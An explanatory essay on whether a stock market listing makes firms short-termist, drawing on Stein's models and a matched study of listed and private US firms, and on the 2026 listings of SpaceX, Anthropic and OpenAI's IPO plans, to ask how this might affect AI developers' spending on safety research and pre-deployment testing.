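# Short-termism in listed and private firms, and what it implies for safety work at AI developers

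## What short-termism means and why AI developers raise the question

Short-termism means giving up spending that is worth more than it costs in order to improve a company's near-term results or share price. Economists mostly discuss it in connection with the stock market. The shares of a listed firm (also called a public firm) trade on an exchange, where anyone can buy or sell them. The shares of a private firm do not, and a fairly small group of founders, relatives or investment funds usually owns them. People have suspected for decades that a listing makes managers impatient. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, cite a 1985 article in which Narayanan complained that American managers chose short-term gains at their shareholders' long-term expense. They also cite a later article in which the heads of McKinsey and the Canada Pension Plan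 Investment Board blamed short-termism for weak corporate investment and slow growth. They add that systematic evidence has been hard to find, largely because nobody can observe how a listed firm would have invested without pressure from the stock market.

In 2026 the question arose for companies that build advanced AI. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok chatbot, listed in June. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed in November, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has filed preliminary papers. Such companies pay for safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and for pre-deployment testing, which checks models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Both take money and staff time now, while much of the benefit comes later, as accidents that do not happen. A short-termist manager seems likely to trim this spending early,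 but whether managers do so is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from firms outside AI.

### A project that costs 10 now and pays 15 later

Suppose a firm can spend 10 this year on a project that will bring in 15 in five years. That is a return of about 8.4% a year. The project is worth doing if this return exceeds the firm's cost of capital, which is the yearly return its investors demand because they could get it elsewhere at similar risk. At a cost of capital of 6%, the future 15 is worth 15 ÷ 1.06⁵, or about 11.2, today, so the project makes the owners 1.2 richer.

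Now suppose the firm would earn 100 this year without the project and 90 with it, and stock analysts have forecast 95. The managers reject the project to avoid missing the forecast. This is short-termism because the decision makes this year's accounts look better but costs the owners 1.2.

The same refusal can be sensible. If investors demand 12% a year, perhaps because the firm is young and its revenue uncertain, the future 15 is worth only about 8.5 today and the project loses money. A firm that rejects it is impatient, but with good reason. And if the project was never going to bring in more than 9, cancelling it is the right decision at any cost of capital.

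An outsider reading the accounts would struggle to tell these cases apart, because in each one the budget falls by 10 and the year's profit rises by 10. A cut in research is therefore not evidence of short-termism by itself, and neither is lower investment at listed firms than at private ones. Establishing short-termism requires showing that the abandoned projects were worth doing, which is difficult because abandoned projects produce no results.

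In the models that Asker and colleagues describe, short-termism raises the hurdle rate, the minimum return that managers require before they approve a project. Managers care about today's share price as well as long-run value, and investors do not know exactly how much the firm should invest, so managers can make the firm look more profitable than it is by investing too little. They might insist on a 10% return when capital costs only 6%, and so reject a project that would return 8.4%. Managers might also underinvest because new projects are tiring and they prefer what economists call the quiet life. This motive has nothing to do with the share price, so a study that finds low investment at listed firms has to rule it out.

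"Worth more than it costs" here means worth more to the firm's owners. A safety test might cost 10 and prevent 15 of harm, of which 12 would have fallen on strangers with no way to recover damages. The owners would be paying 10 to avoid a loss of 3, so even a very patient firm, listed or private, may skip the test. Economists call such uncompensated harm to others an externality, and lengthening the firm's horizon does not fix it. An AI developer could therefore underspend on safety, from society's point of view, without being short-termist.

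### Why research is easy to cut

Under US accounting rules, a firm deducts most of its research and development costs from profit in the year it incurs them, on the reasoning that the payoff is too uncertain to count as an asset. When the firm builds a factory, however, it records the building as an asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it.

A firm that spends 10 on research reports 10 less profit this year. A firm that spends 10 on a factory with a twenty-year life reports 0.5 less profit in each of those twenty years. A manager who is 5 short of the profit forecast late in the year can therefore close the gap by cancelling the research project, while cancelling the factory would narrow it by at most 0.5.

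Firms can, however, spread some software development costs over several years, along with the cost of equipment that has uses beyond a single research project. The chips and data centres an AI developer owns therefore reduce its profit gradually, while researchers' salaries and rented computing time mostly reduce it at once. Spending on safety research and pre-deployment testing goes largely to salaries and computing time, as does much of the spending on research that makes models more capable. The accounting treatment alone therefore gives a manager no reason to cut one before the other.

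### What a listing changes

A company normally lists through an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, and must then report regularly to investors. US listed firms file an annual report and three quarterly ones, and have reported quarterly since 1970, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). In May, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, proposed a rule, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), that would let firms file one half-yearly report instead of the quarterly ones.

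The SEC's plan to make half-yearly reporting an option was still only a proposal on 24 November, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, wants to make listing more attractive in general. By his count, the US has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), expected final versions of some of his rules in early 2027. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance commentary, many of the firms that choose half-yearly reporting would probably keep publishing quarterly figures at first, partly because investors want them.

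Analysts at banks and research companies predict each listed firm's quarterly profit, and the average of their predictions usually serves as the firm's earnings target. Many listed firms also publish their own forecasts, called earnings guidance. Private firms set targets too, but they do not normally have to tell outsiders when they miss one.

A listed company's share price also moves every day, whether or not anything has happened. Anthropic's shares swung widely in their first weeks of trading. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price of $83, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Around the end of the month the company was trading at about $1.4 trillion, below its $1.5 trillion valuation at listing, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which drew on the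 Financial Times. On a Thursday in early December the shares stood 45% above the offer price. The company's prospects for 2031 are unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks.

A company's share price directly affects its staff. Employees of young technology companies often take part of their pay in shares. While the company is private, they can generally sell only when it or an investor arranges a sale. After a listing, and usually a waiting period of some months, they can sell on any trading day. SpaceX's listing stood to benefit more than 4,400 current and former employees, according to a New York Times report cited in Mint's *SpaceX makes Nasdaq debut at $150* (2026). An engineer who plans to sell in March has a new reason to care about the price that month. But she may also have stayed for years because she expected this sale, so the effect on her patience is unclear.

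Companies go public despite this pressure because a listing also has benefits. Asker and colleagues mention cheaper finance, wider sharing of risk and a better chance of hiring qualified people, with disclosure requirements as a drawback. For AI developers, finance matters most. They need chips, data centres, electricity and researchers who command multimillion-dollar offers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in an April interview quoted by Fortune (2026) that the public markets are "much bigger than the private markets". A company with more cash can also afford more safety work, if it chooses to do it.

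### "Private" covers very different owners

Private firms are usually thought to be patient. Asker and colleagues point out that owners often manage such firms themselves, and that where they do not, a few large shareholders who cannot easily sell have good reason to monitor the managers and protect long-term value. This describes a family manufacturer well. A founder or family with no plan to sell can wait decades for an investment to pay off, although they may also be cautious because most of their wealth is in the firm.

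Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies. A fund typically has a life of around ten years and must then return money to its own investors, so it eventually needs the company to list or find a buyer. Until then, it can tolerate years of losses as long as the company's valuation keeps rising. Buyout funds buy whole companies, usually with borrowed money, and normally hope to sell them within several years. In the meantime, the company has to service the debt. A manager under a buyout fund has no daily share price to worry about, but she may have a tighter budget and a firmer deadline than most managers of listed firms.

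OpenAI is private but does not resemble the family manufacturer. Exame reported that the likely investors in its latest funding round included the venture firms Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as SoftBank, a publicly traded Japanese group. OpenAI has also been under considerable pressure lately. The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter (carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). That figure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it measures the current pace of revenue rather than a full year's actual revenue. Investors told the newspaper that they had grown more worried about OpenAI's finances. In September the company had hoped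 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December, according to Exame, it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to sign up.

So a private firm can miss its targets, see the miss reported in the newspapers and find it harder to raise money in its next round. OpenAI has more room to miss targets than a weaker company would, since it reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter. It has also taken on some habits of a listed firm before listing. In the interview that Fortune quoted, Friar said that OpenAI already measured its revenue as a listed firm would have to. Comparing a company just before and just after its IPO may therefore miss the part of the change that began earlier.

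### Where SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI stand

Several large AI developers, including Google (through its parent Alphabet) and Meta, have been listed for years as parts of bigger businesses. In 2026, companies whose shares investors buy largely for their AI are joining them on the stock market.

SpaceX began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026. It sold shares at $135 and raised about $75 billion, according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). Earlier that year it had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. Rockets and satellite internet remain a big part of the business, which makes it harder to read SpaceX's share price as a judgement on its AI work. Musk holds roughly 85% of the shareholder votes, so other investors can sell their shares but cannot outvote him.

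Anthropic listed on the same exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) notes that the company set aside up to a fifth of the shares for retail investors, meaning members of the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly addressed the worry about short-termism that day. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The statement, which Hindustan Times printed, is a clear public commitment, but it is not evidence of how the company will behave in a quarter when keeping the promise is expensive.

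OpenAI is still private. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (8 June 2026), it announced that it had submitted a draft registration document for an IPO. It said it had not decided on timing because some of the things it wanted to do, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company".

Since then the date has slipped, and the explanations have varied. At the end of June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman ruled out 2026 and gave safety as a reason, telling Fortune that with everything happening on that front, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be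 ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December Exame was reporting that OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027, in a market that had become less welcoming to AI shares.

These motives can coexist. Altman's remark is interesting because the head of a leading AI developer cited safety work as a reason not to list yet. But it is weak evidence that a listing harms such work, since he also had ordinary financial reasons to wait, and safety is the more flattering reason to give.

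Two questions need better evidence than executives' statements. The first is whether a stock market listing shortens a firm's horizon, compared with the kind of private ownership it replaces. The second is whether any such effect changes spending on safety research and pre-deployment testing, or affects other spending instead.

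## Why a stock market listing could shorten or lengthen a firm's horizon

In the 1980s, many academic economists believed that well-informed investors would deter short-termism at listed firms. If managers abandoned good projects to raise this year's profit, investors would allow for it and the share price would not rise, so managers who cared about the price would have no reason to do it. Michael Jensen, one of the best known of these economists, blamed short-sighted decisions on managers who owned little stock and whose pay depended on accounting profit.

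Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about today's share price may give up good investments even though they cannot systematically fool investors. His model is still the usual starting point for research on short-termism. Bebchuk and Levit (2019), in *Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?*, put the paper's citations at more than 3,500, and Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026) start from his model in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*.

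### How managers get trapped

In Stein's model, a firm's profit has a lasting part, which drifts up or down over the years, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody, including the managers, can see the two parts separately. Investors use total profit to estimate the firm's future profit. A good year raises the share price because some of the improvement will probably last.

Managers can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's by selling an asset too early or turning down a project that would earn more than the firm's cost of capital. Stein treats this as borrowing from next year's profit at a high interest rate, so the firm is worth most when managers borrow nothing. The rate rises as they borrow more, because they first give up projects that barely beat the cost of capital and then give up better ones.

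The model also assumes that investors cannot observe how much managers borrow, and that managers care partly about today's share price. Managers might care because they plan to sell some of their own shares, because their pay depends on the price, or because the firm needs to issue new shares soon.

If investors believed that managers never borrowed from future profits, a manager could borrow a little, and investors would mistake part of the rise in reported profit for a lasting improvement. Investors understand this temptation, so they estimate how much a manager in her position would borrow and subtract it from the reported figure. On average they value the firm correctly. But they subtract the same amount whether or not she has borrowed, so if she stops, they will conclude that the business has got worse. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each act sensibly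 but end up worse off than if they could have cooperated.

The result is a hurdle rate above the cost of capital. If h is the hurdle rate, r the cost of capital, π the fraction of their shares that managers sell at today's price, and α the weight investors put on the latest profit when they forecast future profit, Stein's condition amounts to:

1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

When π is zero, h equals r and managers invest correctly. For example, if the cost of capital is 6% and managers sell 2% of their shares each year, the hurdle rate is about 11.8% when α is 0.1 and about 26% when α is 0.5. A fairly small interest in today's price can therefore distort decisions a lot when investors infer a great deal from each year's profit.

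### A worked example

The following illustration is simpler than Stein's model but works in the same way. A manager chooses b, the amount of profit to shift forward, to maximise

a·m·b − (1 − a)·b²/(2k)

A manager puts weight a on today's share price and weight 1 − a on the firm's long-run value. Investors raise their valuation of the firm by m for each extra unit of profit. If she shifts b units of profit from the future to the present, the firm loses b²/(2k) of long-run value, where k is the ease of shifting profit. The loss grows with the square of b because she gives up better and better projects. She does best where her gain from shifting one more unit, a·m, equals her loss, (1 − a)·b/k, which gives b = k·a·m/(1 − a).

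If k = 10, m = 2 and a = 0.2, the manager shifts 5 of earnings into this year, and the firm loses 1.25 in value. If the business would otherwise earn 100 this year, she reports 105. Investors expect the shift, so they subtract 5 and get 100.

Suppose she honestly reports 100 instead. Investors still subtract 5, conclude that the business earned only 95, and value the firm 10 lower. She gives that drop a weight of 0.2, so it counts as a loss of 2 to her. Honest reporting also saves the firm 1.25, which is worth 1 to her at a weight of 0.8. She ends up worse off by 1, although an owner who never planned to sell would benefit.

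Cutting a, the weight on today's price, to a quarter of its earlier value (0.05) lowers b to about 1.05 and reduces the loss by more than 95%, to about 0.06. So a listing that makes managers slightly more attentive to the share price may do almost no harm. How much their attention increases matters more than whether it increases at all.

The loss also depends on m, how strongly the share price responds to current profit. Investors in a young biotechnology company learn little from this year's profit, because the company's future depends on a drug that does not exist yet. If m is 0.2 instead of 2, and a is again 0.2, the manager shifts only 0.5 and the loss is about 0.01. Jensen had pointed to start-ups with high share prices and no profit as evidence that the stock market does not punish long-term investment. Stein replied that mature firms may face much more pressure. A money manager had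 told him the analysts' joke about high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive."

A loss-making company may still face pressure, because investors may judge it by something other than profit. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied firms that choose between emphasising growth and profit margins while investors' focus shifts between the two. If investors mainly watch revenue growth, a manager has a reason to pull revenue forward and neglect work that does not produce revenue.

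Stein also worried about research ventures inside mature companies, because managers can cut a venture's budget to raise the company's profit. He gave the example of Analog Devices, a listed chip maker that in 1980 set up a subsidiary to invest in small technology firms. Analog's profit did not include the small firms' losses until accounting standards changed in 1985. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. This fits the theory, but Analog is only one company and may have had other reasons to invest less.

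### Takeovers and careers

A low share price can also lead to a takeover. In an earlier model, from Stein's *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (1988), shareholders are imperfectly informed about the firm, so a temporary fall in profit may leave the shares too cheap and let a bidder buy the firm for less than it is worth. Managers prop up current profit to prevent this. The size of the problem depends partly on what shareholders believe and on how much bidders know about the firm.

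Control shares, whose voting power exceeds their claim on profit, can remove most of the threat of a takeover, because a founder with enough of them can refuse any bid. She may still want a good price for shares she plans to sell.

Narayanan (1985) attributed the pressure to the job market instead. A manager who knows more about her decisions than the shareholders do may choose a project with quick profits to build a reputation and earn a higher wage sooner. The temptation is stronger for less experienced managers and weaker when the contract is long or the business is risky, according to *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results*, a summary from his business school, Michigan Ross. This mechanism does not obviously depend on a stock market listing. A manager hired by a family firm or a buyout fund also has a reputation to build, so career worries could make private firms short-termist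 as well.

### Reasons a listing could help

If a listing lowers a firm's cost of capital from 12% to 6%, many slow projects become worthwhile, including the earlier example that returns 8.4%. But the pressure in Stein's model may offset some of this gain. With the numbers used above, managers of the listed firm would demand a return of 11.8%, almost the same as a private firm that pays 12% for capital and faces no pressure from a share price. Whether a listing lengthens or shortens a firm's horizon therefore depends on how much it lowers the cost of capital and how strongly managers react to the share price.

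Cash can also reduce the pressure to show short-term profit. Stein argued that managers who expect to issue shares soon will inflate profit beforehand, while those with ample reserves can ignore investors for a while. A company that raises a very large sum in its IPO may therefore have less need to impress investors the following year than it did before listing. This benefit ends when the money runs out, and AI developers spend quickly.

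Share prices can also reflect profits that are many years away. When a company announces a credible plan to modernise its factories, its share price can rise immediately, so even a trader who sells next week gains. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* presents this as the ideal case and examines how it can fail. For example, trades unrelated to the firm's prospects may make prices swing too much, which could raise the cost of capital.

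The effect of a listing depends largely on whether investors can judge distant profits. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2023) presents a theory in which managers invest too little because the share price only partly reflects the value of their projects. Underinvestment is worse in this theory when investors have good information about next year but the project pays off in ten years.

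Share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investment. Jensen thought this showed that the stock market does not make managers short-sighted, but Stein argued that prices would also rise if managers were approving too few projects. If managers approve only projects that return at least 12%, investors who hear of a new project can expect a high return, so the price should rise more than it would if managers also approved projects returning 7%.

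Paying managers in shares has less obvious effects than Stein's model might suggest. *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon* (Narayanan, 1996) found that managers paid only in cash invest too little in the long term, while those paid only in stock invest too much. A mix of cash and restricted stock, which managers cannot sell freely, can lead them to invest the right amount.

A different objection is that the pressure may be justified, because managers may keep projects going for enjoyment or for the prestige of a bigger firm. Thakor (2020), in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, argues that managers prefer long projects because these let them extract more from the firm, so a short horizon is best for some companies. Stein replied to this school that outsiders who cannot see everything a manager does are unlikely to eliminate only the bad projects.

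In Bebchuk and Levit's version of the model, making a manager easier to replace tempts her to inflate early results, but it also lets shareholders remove a bad manager. Even long-term shareholders may therefore accept some short-termism. Shareholders who plan to sell soon would choose the same rules, because buyers can see the rules and will pay less for a firm whose rules encourage waste. Short-termism in this model comes from what the manager can hide, and taking votes away from impatient shareholders does not fix it.

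Short-term pressure may benefit shareholders but harm others. In Terry's (2022) model, managers overspend on research because they benefit from it personally, and short-term pressure restrains them. But research also benefits people outside the firm, so the pressure lowers growth and welfare across the economy. The same reasoning could apply to safety spending if much of the harm it prevents would fall on people outside the firm.

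### What private ownership does instead

A private company that needs money is in a similar position to Stein's listed firm before a share issue. If it expects to sell shares to venture investors in six months, the price will depend on how well it seems to be doing. Investors may look for a certain level of revenue or a product that has reached customers. The founder then has a reason to hurry the launch and postpone work that doesn't help her reach that milestone. The pressure eases once the company raises the money and returns as the money runs out.

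A venture fund that has to return money in three years gains from a project that pays off in eight only if the price it gets for its stake reflects the project's expected returns. If the fund might sell its stake on the stock market, managers may start worrying about public investors well before the listing.

Private investors usually see more of what happens inside a firm than public shareholders do. A venture investor on the board can ask why a testing budget has fallen, so the manager cannot hide the cut. Stein made a similar point about Japanese banks that belonged to the same industrial group as the firms they financed. Because the banks were well informed, managers had less need to impress them with this year's profit. Private owners may therefore put as much pressure on managers as public shareholders do, but be more difficult to mislead.

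Ferreira, Manso and Silva (2014), in *Incentives to Innovate and the Decision to Go Public or Private*, concluded that a firm should be private when it explores new ideas and listed when it exploits existing ones. In the 2012 working version, a founder picks either a conventional project with known odds or an exploratory one whose odds she can learn only by trying it. Later she may sell her shares, and sometimes she must because she needs cash. Outsiders never see which project she chose, and they see its early results only if the firm is listed.

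In an invented example, each project runs for two periods and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The conventional project succeeds half the time, so it earns 1 on average. The exploratory project succeeds only 40% of the time at first, but after one success its chance of another is 90%. If it fails, the founder switches to the conventional project in the second period. Exploring therefore earns 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.06 on average, more than the conventional project.

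Suppose the firm is listed and investors expect it to explore. When they see an early success, they value the firm at 1.9. A founder who secretly chose the conventional project gets an early success more often, and she can then sell the firm for 1.9 when it is worth only 1.5. Her average payoff is 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.2, more than the 1.06 from exploring. Investors therefore cannot count on exploration, and in equilibrium the listed firm chooses the conventional project at least some of the time.

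A private founder, by contrast, may be tempted to explore too much. If her project fails early, outsiders do not know it, and she can sell them her shares for more than they are worth because they think she may simply need cash. Exploratory projects fail more often than conventional ones, so being able to sell after a failure makes them more attractive to her. She may choose to explore even when the conventional project is worth more.

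The cost of capital can reverse the choice here as well. Suppose the project needs 0.5, and raising money costs 20% of the shares' value privately but only 10% on the stock market. The founder must sell shares worth 0.625 if she raises the money privately, or about 0.556 if she lists. Listing saves her 0.069, while exploring gains her at most 0.06, so she lists and explores less.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that a private founder can sell to the public without revealing an early failure. A company that lists must publish audited accounts and describe its risks. The more buyers can learn before an IPO, the less reason there is to expect private firms to be more adventurous than listed ones.

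### Which spending should fall first

These theories often agree that a listing will change investment, but disagree about which kind. In Stein's model, managers first cut spending that investors cannot see. His examples include extra customer service staff and low prices to win market share. Both are investments, but in the accounts they look like higher costs or weaker sales, so a manager who cuts the staff or raises prices looks more efficient.

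Spending that investors can see may even be too high. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, showed that managers who care about the short-term share price underinvest when investors cannot observe the amount spent, and overinvest when investors can observe the amount but not how productive it is. A listed firm might therefore overspend on a laboratory that investors can see and hire too few people to work in it.

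Research spending falls between these cases. Firms report a total for research and development, which helps investors distinguish it from ordinary costs, but the total does not show what the money paid for. A manager could keep the total steady while moving people from work that pays off in ten years to next year's product. Likewise, an AI developer could report record research spending in the same year that it shortened its pre-deployment testing.

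The other theories lead to different expectations:

- If pressure mainly removes waste, firms that cut spending should perform at least as well afterwards.
- If cheaper capital matters most, the firms that were shortest of money should expand most after listing.
- If careers are the cause, inexperienced managers on short contracts should behave alike in listed and private firms.
- If Ferreira and colleagues are right, a listed firm may spend as much on research as a private one but choose safer projects.

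Stein warned that short-termism is hard to detect with accounting data, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the spending that accounts record best, which is spending on plant and equipment. Listed firms may spend as much on factories as private firms do and still be cutting something less visible. If they spend less on factories, the difference is hard to explain by hidden cuts alone, because investors can see a factory.

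## Comparisons of similar listed and private firms

Asker and colleagues found that in an average year between 2002 and 2011, private American firms added property, plant and equipment worth 6.8% of their total assets, while listed firms of similar size in the same industries added 3.7%. Stein's warning makes physical investment seem an unlikely place to find short-termism, but Asker and colleagues' theory allows for it, because investors who can see a cut may still not know that it was a mistake. Economists using other data have since found no such gap in physical investment, and have found that listed firms spend more than private ones on research.

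### How a matched comparison works

Listed companies are on average far bigger than private ones and work in different industries, so a simple comparison of the two groups can't isolate the effect of stock market pressure. A matched comparison pairs each listed firm with a private firm of about the same size in the same industry, and sometimes of similar age or profitability, then averages the differences. Economists have used this method to study investment, borrowing costs, dividends and pollution.

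The private firm is used to estimate how much the listed firm would have invested without a listing. This works only if the two firms do not differ in some other way that affects both listing and investment. That condition may not hold, because firms do not list at random. Suppose a firm has plans that would lead it to invest 12% of its assets a year. It lists to fund them, then cuts investment to 10% because of pressure from the share price. The matched private firm has more ordinary plans and invests 8%. Listing appears to have raised investment by 2 percentage points, when it actually lowered it by 2. The error can also go the other way. If owners tend to sell when their best opportunities are behind them, listed firms will invest less even without pressure from the share price.

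Matching on more characteristics helps only up to a point. Listed firms tend to hold more cash than private ones, partly because they can raise it more easily. Matching them to equally cash-rich private firms would select unusual private firms and hide part of the effect of being listed. Asker and colleagues therefore first matched on size and industry alone, then added other characteristics as checks.

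### The Sageworks data

Few private American firms have to publish accounts, so Asker and colleagues got their data on private firms from Sageworks, a company that collects data from accounting firms on all their unlisted corporate clients and hides the clients' names. After dropping financial firms, utilities, non-profits and firms with faulty accounts, they had 99,040 private firms to compare with 4,360 listed ones.

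The average listed firm had assets of $2.9 billion and the average private firm $13.5 million. For each listed firm, the economists found the private firm closest in size in the same narrow industry, and kept the pair only if the larger firm had less than twice the assets of the smaller. One private firm could be matched to several listed firms. This left 2,595 listed firms and 1,476 private ones, with average assets of $364 million and $337 million. The matched listed firms were small by stock market standards, and 71% of them came from the smallest tenth.

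The main measure of investment was the year's increase in property, plant and equipment, before depreciation, divided by the firm's total assets at the start of the year. It includes factories that a firm buys as well as those it builds. Listed firms can pay for acquisitions with their own shares, so leaving acquisitions out might have understated their investment.

Most firms invest little in most years, which the averages don't show. The median private firm invested 1.6% of its assets and the median listed firm 1.5%. The difference was much larger in years of heavy investment, when a private firm at the 95th percentile of its group invested 35.8% of its assets and a listed firm at the 95th percentile of its group invested 22.3%. So listed firms invested about as much as private ones in an ordinary year, but their big expansions were smaller or rarer.

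The matched firms still differed in other ways. The listed ones had an average operating loss of 2.8% of assets, while the private ones earned 11.1%. The median listed firm was profitable, so a minority with heavy losses must have pulled the average down. When the economists also matched on profitability, sales growth, debt and cash, the investment gap narrowed from 3.1 percentage points to 2.3. Adjusting statistically for the remaining differences in sales growth and profitability narrowed it to 1.5. Matching on age as well as size and industry widened it to 5.5. Listed firms invested less in every comparison, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which private firms count as similar.

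### How firms respond to new opportunities

Private firms might invest more simply because their owners waste money on expansion. Asker and colleagues therefore also tested whether firms invest more when their opportunities improve. Economists often measure opportunities with Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm divided by the accounting value of its assets. A high Q suggests that new assets would be worth more than they cost. Private firms have no share price, so the study used sales growth instead. Leaving out the terms for profitability, the year and the individual firm, the equation was:

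investment ÷ assets = 0.118 × sales growth − 0.091 × sales growth × listed

Here "listed" is 1 for a listed firm and 0 for a private one. If sales growth rises by 10 percentage points, a private firm's investment rises by about 1.2% of its assets and a listed firm's by about 0.3%. The equation compares each firm with itself in other years, so the result is not due to some firms always investing more than others. Both groups' investment responded less to sales growth during and after the financial crisis, but private firms remained over four times as responsive as listed ones.

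The largest listed firms are an exception to this pattern. When the economists divided all listed firms into ten groups by size, the coefficient on sales growth was around 0.04 in the nine groups of smaller firms and 0.162 in the group of the largest. The largest listed firms therefore responded more strongly to sales growth than the private firms in the matched sample did.

### Share prices and profit news

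A slow response could also come from managers who dislike effort. To distinguish this from short-termism, Asker and colleagues looked at how strongly share prices react to news about profit. In Stein's model, a manager gains more from inflating this year's profit the more weight investors give it, and gains nothing if they ignore it. A manager who merely dislikes effort should behave the same way however much weight investors give profit.

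Accounting researchers use the earnings response coefficient to measure how strongly share prices react to profit news. For every quarterly profit announcement in an industry, the economists calculated the surprise (actual earnings per share minus the median analyst forecast) and the return on the firm's shares over the three days around the announcement, compared with firms of similar size. The coefficient is the slope of the best-fit line relating returns to surprises. If the same surprise lifts share prices by 5% in one industry and 1% in another, the first industry's coefficient is five times as large.

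The economists assigned each private firm the coefficient of the listed firms in its industry, because private firms have no share price. The private firms could then serve as a control group. An industry whose share prices react strongly to profit may have unusual technology or fast growth, but these should affect both its listed and private firms, while short-termism should affect only the listed ones.

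If c is the earnings response coefficient, the estimates for how strongly investment responds to sales growth are roughly:

- private firms: 0.11 + 0.03c
- listed firms: 0.09 − 0.34c

When c is zero, the two groups respond about equally, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. When c is 0.2, the private firms' response is about 0.12 and the listed firms' is about 0.02. Almost all of the change is in the listed firms' response, as Stein's model predicts.

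This is the study's best evidence for short-termism in particular, because neither laziness nor a taste for expansion obviously predicts it, but it is not conclusive. When the economists divided firms into 48 industries instead of the original 30, the estimated effect was smaller and only marginally significant. The control group also cannot remove differences that affect only listed firms. For example, if listed firms in these industries respond to good news by hiring researchers rather than buying machines, they will look sluggish in data that cover only machines.

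Listed firms also responded less to opportunities when frequent traders owned more of their shares, and when they habitually met or beat analysts' forecasts. According to the paper, short-termism should not be treated as the only explanation. In *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, a summary of Asker and Ljungqvist's work from their business school, Asker named "differences in ownership and agency problems" as the leading candidates. Agency problems include any conflict between managers and owners.

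### Objections to the study

In *Do publicly-traded firms invest myopically?* (2018), an early draft of their own study, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues objected that Sageworks firms are not a random sample of private firms. The figures for listed firms also came from a different database, so some of the apparent differences might reflect how the data were compiled. Asker and colleagues had argued that selection happens among accountants rather than their clients, because a participating accountant submits data on every unlisted corporate client. Firms that fail also stay in the historical data. The database over-represents larger private firms, which is an advantage when comparing them with listed ones.

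This answers the worry that only successful firms send in their accounts, but the participating accountants' clients may still be unusual. For example, a private firm might hire a national accounting firm because it plans to borrow and expand. Because the firms' names are hidden, outsiders cannot easily check how common such firms are.

Asker and colleagues also assume that private firms are patient. In a Federal Reserve survey they analysed, 94% of larger private firms had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder managed 83% of them. Sageworks does not record ownership, so they compared sole proprietorships and partnerships, which owners usually run themselves, with private corporations. The two groups responded about equally to opportunities, which suggests that private corporations in the sample were no more prone to conflicts between managers and owners than businesses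 with a single owner.

Firms that choose to list might have invested less anyway, so the economists used an instrumental variable, an outside influence on whether a firm lists that they assumed affects its investment in no other way. They chose the supply of venture capital in a firm's home state two years after its founding. Firms founded where venture capital was plentiful were more likely to be listed many years later. With this method, listed firms invested 3.8 percentage points less than private ones, although the estimate was only marginally significant. The economists acknowledged that their assumption would fail if states with plenty of venture capital still offered better opportunities decades later. It could also fail if venture investors changed firms in lasting ways, for instance by steering them towards software, which needs few buildings.

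Firms' stage of life seems to matter less. Younger firms may adopt new technology more readily, but the matched private firms were older on average than the listed firms, at 36 years against 30. The gap in responsiveness was 0.091 in the main sample. It fell to 0.080 when the economists also matched on age, and to 0.070 when they matched on accumulated profit, another sign of maturity.

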